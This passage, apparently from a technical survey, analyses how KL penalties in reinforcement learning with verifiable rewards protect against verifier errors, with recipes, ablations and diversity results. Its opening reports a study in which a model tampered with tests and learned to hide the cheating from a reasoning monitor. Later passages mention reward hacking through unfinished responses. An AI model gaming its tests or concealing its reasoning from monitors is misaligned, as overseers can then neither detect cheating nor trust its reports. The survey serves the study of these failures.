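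Xu also discusses work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could cheat by tampering with the tests. When they penalized cheating that a monitor detected in the model's written reasoning, the model passed more tests honestly. It also learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning, so the monitor almost never caught it. Xu describes this as an abrupt policy shift, but acknowledges that nobody knows how large the change in reward was. The penalty may well be a large change, and a large change in behaviour would then be expected whether or not the policy varies continuously with the reward.

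### Sudden changes during training

In the theorems, discontinuity refers to how the optimal policy changes when the reward changes. A training curve shows how one policy changes over time under a fixed reward. The policy can change abruptly during training even if the optimal policy varies gradually with the reward, and vice versa.

According to Rad and colleagues' equation, a model trained with a perfect verifier and constant C takes more than five times as long to go from a 0.1% success rate to 10% as it does to go from 10% to 90%. On a graph, the model seems to learn nothing for most of the run and then suddenly improves, even though the reward never changes and the equation is smooth.

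The unregularized optimum can also jump without a noticeable difference in the trained models. It reverses between J = 0.01 and J = −0.01, but if we start from a success rate of 12.8% and train for as long as in the programming experiments, the equation gives two success rates within 0.1 points of each other.

The step at which a model starts to exploit its verifier is weak evidence about continuity. Gupta and Joshi cite runs where the true reward stopped following the received reward around step 250 or 450. The timing probably reflects how long each policy took to find a false positive and reinforce it. Xu similarly distinguishes the theory, which concerns optimal policies, from the noise in sampling and gradient estimates, which can push a policy from one nearly optimal strategy to another.

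### Isolating the effect of the penalty

To measure the effect of a KL penalty, an experimenter would have to keep the reward error fixed and vary β. Zhang and Rad et al. both used β = 0 throughout, so we can't tell from their results what a penalty would have changed. Comparing their runs with those of El Mansouri et al. doesn't help, because the runs also differed in model, task and clipping. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes lists the reward, error and result for 16 studies, but not the KL coefficient.

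The experiment would need at least one clean reward and one wrong one at every β. The KL penalty slows learning even when the reward is perfect, so a difference in accuracy between β = 0 and β = 0.1 under a wrong reward could be unrelated to the error. The experiment should therefore test whether the gap between policies trained on the clean and wrong rewards shrinks as β grows. It should measure that gap in the probabilities of sampled responses as well as in accuracy, because two equally accurate policies can have few responses in common.

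Such runs would also have to be long enough for the penalty to matter. In Rad and colleagues' runs with a perfect verifier, the log-odds of success rose by about 0.58. By the earlier natural-gradient estimate, stopping there has the same effect as a KL coefficient of 1.72. Adding a penalty with β = 0.04 would raise the effective coefficient to only 1.74, a difference that would be hard to detect with five seeds, while β = 1 would raise it to 2.27.

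## Training runs and published recipes with and without the KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty in 2025, mostly to train faster, save memory or score higher on benchmarks. Few of their reports cover how the trained model would change if the verifier were slightly different. The reports do show which coefficients developers use and what goes wrong in long runs with and without the penalty.

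### Who dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and its university partners, omits the KL penalty. When developers train on human preferences, they want to change the model's behaviour without moving it far from the starting model. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its start, so the paper considers the penalty unnecessary. The recipe brought Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 30% for a plain GRPO run. But the paper attributes this gain to five other changes, so the gain isn't evidence about the penalty.

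Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that training with a rule-based verifier doesn't need the KL penalty. Developers train a reward model on responses from the reference policy, and the penalty keeps the new policy where that reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier, they say, isn't limited to such a region. Removing the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference policy needs. Their method, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards and by the length of the response.

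In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5 base models with up to 32 billion parameters. They found that the penalty slowed training and added a setting to tune. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and dropped the penalty after it pulled a model back towards the reference model.

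Later papers often cite *DAPO* for omitting the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025) simply adopts this choice. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also adopts it, but says that the penalty may restrict exploration, a stronger claim than that it is unnecessary.

### Who kept it

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a long run training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β = 0.0001. It argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models, and that a model that can already reason benefits from staying near a good starting point. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, the developers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer.

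Other recipes don't follow this division. He et al. dropped the penalty for models from the same distilled family as NVIDIA's. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trains base models directly and keeps the penalty in its objective. A survey of early replications, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists MiMo and SRPO as recipes without a penalty, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL as recipes with one. All four teams reported good results.

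In 2026, Lambert described the penalty as disappearing from recipes for agents, models that use tools over many turns. The GLM-5 recipe removed it, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's group also set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Anchor | Stated reason |
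|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 0 | None | Long reasoning moves far from the starting model |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | None | A rule-based verifier removes the worry about unfamiliar responses; saves memory |
| Hu and colleagues | 0 | None | Faster and more stable training, less tuning |
| He and colleagues | 0 | None | The penalty held back later training |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Recent copy of the policy, after resets | Stability and variety in outputs |
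| GLM-5, as Lambert reports | 0 | None | Faster improvement |
| TMax, as Lambert reports | 0 | None | A small penalty lowered reward |

These recipes are a biased sample. *DAPO* notes that OpenAI's post on o1 and the DeepSeek-R1 report leave out key training details, and a company that publishes no recipe may use any KL coefficient. Liu and colleagues point out that most projects of this kind start from Qwen2.5 models, which answer questions readily even before reinforcement learning. A less capable starting model might need different settings.

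### Does a fixed rule remove the need for a penalty?

A rule-based verifier doesn't change as the policy changes, as Liu and colleagues say, but its error rate can, because the policy's responses are different. For example, a checker that accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 does no harm until the policy starts producing slightly wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi's objection to measuring error rates on a fixed set of outputs therefore applies to rule-based verifiers as well as learned ones.

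The published recipes show that a fixed rule for checking answers needs care. *DAPO* rewrites mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer, which is easier to check. Hu and colleagues leave out multiple-choice questions and proofs because their rule can't evaluate them reliably. Xin found false positives in answer checkers, so Hu and colleagues' claim that a minimal reward leaves no room for reward hacking is too strong. NVIDIA's developers accept a mathematics answer if either of two checkers accepts it, which reduces false negatives but keeps every false positive from both checkers.

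He and colleagues saw a related failure in a run without a KL penalty, where they ignored responses that hit the length limit instead of counting them as wrong. Accuracy on completed responses rose, but more and more responses hit the limit and overall accuracy fell. They describe this as apparent reward hacking. It could happen even if the answer checker made no mistakes, because a model could avoid a bad mark by not finishing.

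The KL penalties that developers actually use give very little protection against verifier errors, so removing them gives up little. At β = 0.001, the softmax optimum is almost completely exposed to wrong verdicts, as calculated earlier. NVIDIA's coefficient is ten times smaller, at 0.0001. Keeping the total variation bound below 0.1 at that value requires the reward error's span to be below 0.00004, and resetting the reference weakens the guarantee further. A coefficient of 0.1 would give more meaningful protection, but no recipe in the table uses one.

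### Does long reasoning have to move far from the base model?

The KL divergence of a complete response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small changes add up. He et al. note that distilled R1 models write more than 10,000 tokens on average for AIME 2024 problems. If training changes the next-token probabilities by an average divergence of 0.05, the total over 10,000 tokens is 500. The penalty would be 20 at β = 0.04, 0.5 at β = 0.001 and 0.05 at β = 0.0001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

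This is a good argument against a large coefficient in long-reasoning runs, but higher accuracy doesn't require so much drift. If π0 solves a problem 10% of the time, the filtered model, which keeps only π0's correct responses, always solves it. Its KL divergence from π0 is log 10, or about 2.3, however long the responses are. A network may be unable to reach that policy, because changes that help on one problem also affect its responses to others.

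Liu and colleagues also gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that it already showed some habits of long reasoning, such as writing "wait" and trying to verify its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. Training may therefore have made existing habits more common, which can still require a large divergence from the base model if those habits were rare.

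Error rates measured on π0's samples also become less informative as the policy drifts from π0. If the policy has to move far, that is a reason to keep auditing the verifier during training, with or without a KL penalty.

### The cost of keeping a reference model

A reference copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the system has to run it on every sampled response. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduces the memory needed because switching those weights off recovers the original model.

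Verifier errors don't refute this argument and may strengthen it. A developer could use the saved computation for more test cases or a second check of accepted answers. Removing a consistent false positive helps at every β, whereas a KL penalty with β = 0.001 does little to stop the policy from exploiting it.

### What the ablations found

In an ablation, He and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint, either keeping β the same or setting it to zero. When they kept the penalty, the model's divergence from the reference quickly fell towards zero and its accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much.

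The exact objective doesn't predict this result. At β = 0.001, one percentage point of accuracy offsets 10 units of KL divergence, so the best policy would avoid unnecessary drift but keep almost all of its accuracy. The cause is probably the optimization process. The penalty acts on every token, while the reward gradient is a noisy estimate from a small group of responses, so the penalty may influence the updates more than the reward does, even when the reward matters more in the objective.

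*Scaling Up RL* describes a similar problem, in which the penalty increasingly dominates the loss and updates shrink. NVIDIA kept the penalty and changed the reference instead. The two reports make opposite recommendations but agree that a fixed reference can hold back a long run. NVIDIA's resets also restarted the optimizer, so the recovery after a reset can't be attributed to the new reference alone.

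Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the KL penalty in the loss, with it in the reward, and without it. Training without the penalty gave the best average performance on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They saw a similar advantage in an earlier test on a Llama model, so the result doesn't depend entirely on Qwen.

Three other papers report the scores from their comparisons of KL coefficients. *AGPO* (2026) tested a variant of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared 0.001 with 0.04. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to explore a scene until it reached a target viewpoint, with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, and the AGPO figure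 is an average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Experiment | Measure | Weaker or no penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGPO* | Average pass@1 | 43.7% (β = 0) | 42.5% (β = 0.001) |
| Satellite images | Classification score | 56.3 (β = 0.001) | 53.9 (β = 0.04) |
| *Where to Look* | Success rate | 9.4% (β = 0.01) | 15.0% (β = 0.05) |

In the AGPO result, training without the penalty scored only about one point higher. The paper recommends β = 0, although it reports that performance at that setting declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. The method relies mainly on making wrong responses less likely, and according to the paper it should depend less on a penalty than ordinary GRPO does.

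In the exploration task, the starting model succeeded 24.8% of the time, so both training runs made it worse. The stronger penalty may look better only because it kept the model closer to where it started. That protection is useful when training goes wrong, but these runs don't show that a penalty would help when training is working.

A stronger penalty didn't always make training steadier. In the satellite-image experiment, the model trained with β = 0.04 wrote long, often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before recovering. One possible cause is GRPO's KL estimator, which contains the ratio π0/π and can become very large when the policy has made a token much less likely.

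### Why a tiny penalty can prevent a collapse

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that even β = 0.0001 prevented this. This seems surprising because such a small coefficient gives almost no protection against an incorrect reward.

Because the KL penalty sums over tokens, even a small β can heavily penalize long nonsense while barely penalizing a fluent wrong answer. If a policy produces 1,000 tokens of nonsense, each with a divergence of 10 from the reference, the total is 10,000. At β = 0.0001 the penalty is then 1, as much as the reward for a correct answer. A policy that always gives the same fluent wrong answer, to which π0 assigns a probability of one in a million, has a total divergence of only 13.8 and a penalty of 0.0014.

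A tiny penalty can therefore discourage broken text while doing almost nothing to discourage a plausible answer that the verifier wrongly accepts. *Scaling Up RL* says that its penalty reduces overfitting to spurious rewards. This may be true of rewards that the policy can earn only by writing very unusual text, but it can't be true in general with a coefficient that small. The penalty also doesn't prevent every kind of broken text. In the third stage of NVIDIA's run, the model began repeating answers and failing to stop, and the developers added a separate penalty for responses that didn't end properly.

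### Other behaviour

Most of these ablations focus on accuracy, but some also report response length. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained a model to translate text. Without a KL penalty, response length fell at first and then fluctuated upwards. Most of the gain in translation quality came before the responses grew much longer. Hu and colleagues also found that responses grew more without a penalty. This fits the theory, since a correctness reward doesn't constrain length unless length affects the chance of being correct.

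Liu and colleagues identify one factor that affects response length in GRPO's loss, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two correct responses have the same advantage but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token of the shorter one receives four times the weight. Among wrong responses, the longer one is discouraged less per token. The loss therefore favours short correct responses and long wrong ones, although both responses in each pair receive the same reward. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length.

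*DAPO* deliberately penalizes long responses. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, minus a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 as a response goes from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. The penalty is always smaller than the gap of 2 between correct and wrong, so in the ideal objective it only affects the ranking among correct responses and among wrong ones. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy still never produces a correct response longer than 16,384 tokens on a problem that also has a correct response below that length.

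Training without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily damage other abilities. Hu and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up from 83.3 for the base model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 55.1 to 74.4. Part of this gain may come from learning to answer questions in the expected format, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned model also beat the base model, with a score of 69.2. Hu and colleagues didn't report these scores for a matching run with a penalty.

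None of these ablations measures sensitivity to reward errors, because each compares KL coefficients under a single reward. Accuracies of 77% without a penalty and 76% with one don't show which model would change more if the reward included a tiny bonus for some style of proof.

### Keeping a variety of answers

The usual measure of variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on verifiable rewards raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level. A KL penalty might help preserve variety, because it favours the filtered model, which can still produce every correct response that π0 can.

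The KL penalty made little difference in the AGPO experiment. Average pass@256 was 77.4% with β = 0, 77.1% with β = 0.0005 and 77.0% with β = 0.001. This could be because training stopped early or because the network can't represent the filtered model. Developers who want varied outputs have mostly used other methods. *DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and He and colleagues add an entropy bonus whose weight rises when entropy falls below a target.

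*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes still penalizing distance from the base model but measuring it differently. The options include the reverse KL divergence, KL(π0‖π), and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two policies' KL divergences from their equal mixture.

These penalties discourage the loss of common responses but protect only weakly against an overrated rare one. In the earlier example, a worthless one-in-a-million response scores 0.2 above all others. With a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 50% under KL(π0‖π) and about 98% under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, so the penalty is at most 0.07, while always giving the worthless response adds 0.2 to the reward.

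Dymetman suggests training the policy to match the filtered model directly, by minimizing the filtered model's KL divergence from the policy. The divergence in this direction is finite for an ordinary language model. In the simplest version, a developer trains the model to imitate the responses from π0 that pass the filter.

The filtered model also has a stability guarantee. Suppose two verifiers disagree on responses with total probability δ under π0, and the more lenient one accepts a share a. The total variation distance between their filtered models is the probability of responses that only the lenient verifier accepts, divided by a, so it is at most δ/a. With δ = 0.001 and a = 0.3, the distance is at most 0.0033. On a problem that π0 almost never solves, a is tiny and the bound no longer guarantees stability.

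### Staying near the base model without a penalty

A run without a penalty may still stay fairly close to its starting point. Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about a million responses with β = 0. Its divergence from the reference rose at first, then fluctuated rather than continuing to grow.

Lambert also summarizes *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on examples. They found that, among policies that do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model, and so forgets less. A curve based on KL(π0‖π), measured on the new task's prompts, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Based on an ablation, they attributed the difference between the two methods to training on on-policy data, meaning responses the model has just written.

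In an extreme example that Lambert also cites, Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate using one way of describing directions and tested them on another. Accuracy on the changed task started at 80.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

This tendency makes sense because a policy can only reinforce responses that it samples. As shown earlier, exact natural-gradient training approaches the filtered model even without a penalty. Training with ordinary gradients does not, so real runs stay close only approximately.

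Keeping the trained policy close enough to the base model would also limit the effect of a reward error. If training on either of two rewards gives a policy with a KL divergence from π0 of at most κ, then by Pinsker's inequality each policy is within √(κ/2) of π0 in total variation, and the two are within √(2κ) of each other. For κ = 0.02, they differ by at most 0.2. But a policy that always passes has a divergence of at least log(1/a), where a is now π0's pass rate. For any problem that π0 solves less than 61% of the time, the bound is then useless because it exceeds 1, the maximum total variation.

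The divergence that predicts forgetting can also be small despite a serious reward error. If a policy gives a worthless response half the time, when π0 gives it one time in a million, and otherwise behaves like π0, then KL(π0‖π) is only 0.69, while KL(π‖π0) is 6.2. So although *RL's Razor* is good evidence that on-policy training preserves existing abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, it doesn't replace the Lipschitz bound.

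### Regularization returns in a different form

Lambert says regularization is coming back for models that use tools, but with a different anchor. The new methods limit how far the policy moves from the sampler, the version of the model that generated the training responses.

The policy that generates the responses can differ from the policy being trained. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the developer may update the weights before it finishes. The software that generates responses can also assign a token a slightly different probability from the software that calculates the gradient. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below five. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out.

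PPO's clipping rule compares the policy with the sampler using the ratio of their probabilities for each token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, far outside the usual 20% limit, although the change moves only 0.09% of the total probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.75 moves 15% but stays within the limit. DPPO, one of the methods that Lambert describes, instead estimates the total variation distance between the policy and the sampler and ignores gradients from tokens where it is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also ignore the gradients of some tokens, but they use different tests.

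These rules make each update more reliable but, like clipping, don't limit total drift from the starting model. Neither does an explicit KL penalty toward the sampler. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, in its GRPO baseline because GRPO otherwise collapsed when rewards were rare and came only at the end. If training reached the optimum for each of 1,000 batches, the reset formula would give an effective coefficient of 0.00004 relative to the starting model.

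Some training runs still use a fixed reference, even for tool use. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trains models to search for information and penalizes their divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model. The earlier theorem applies only to a fixed reference like this one, and how much the penalty protects against a wrong verdict still depends on its coefficient.
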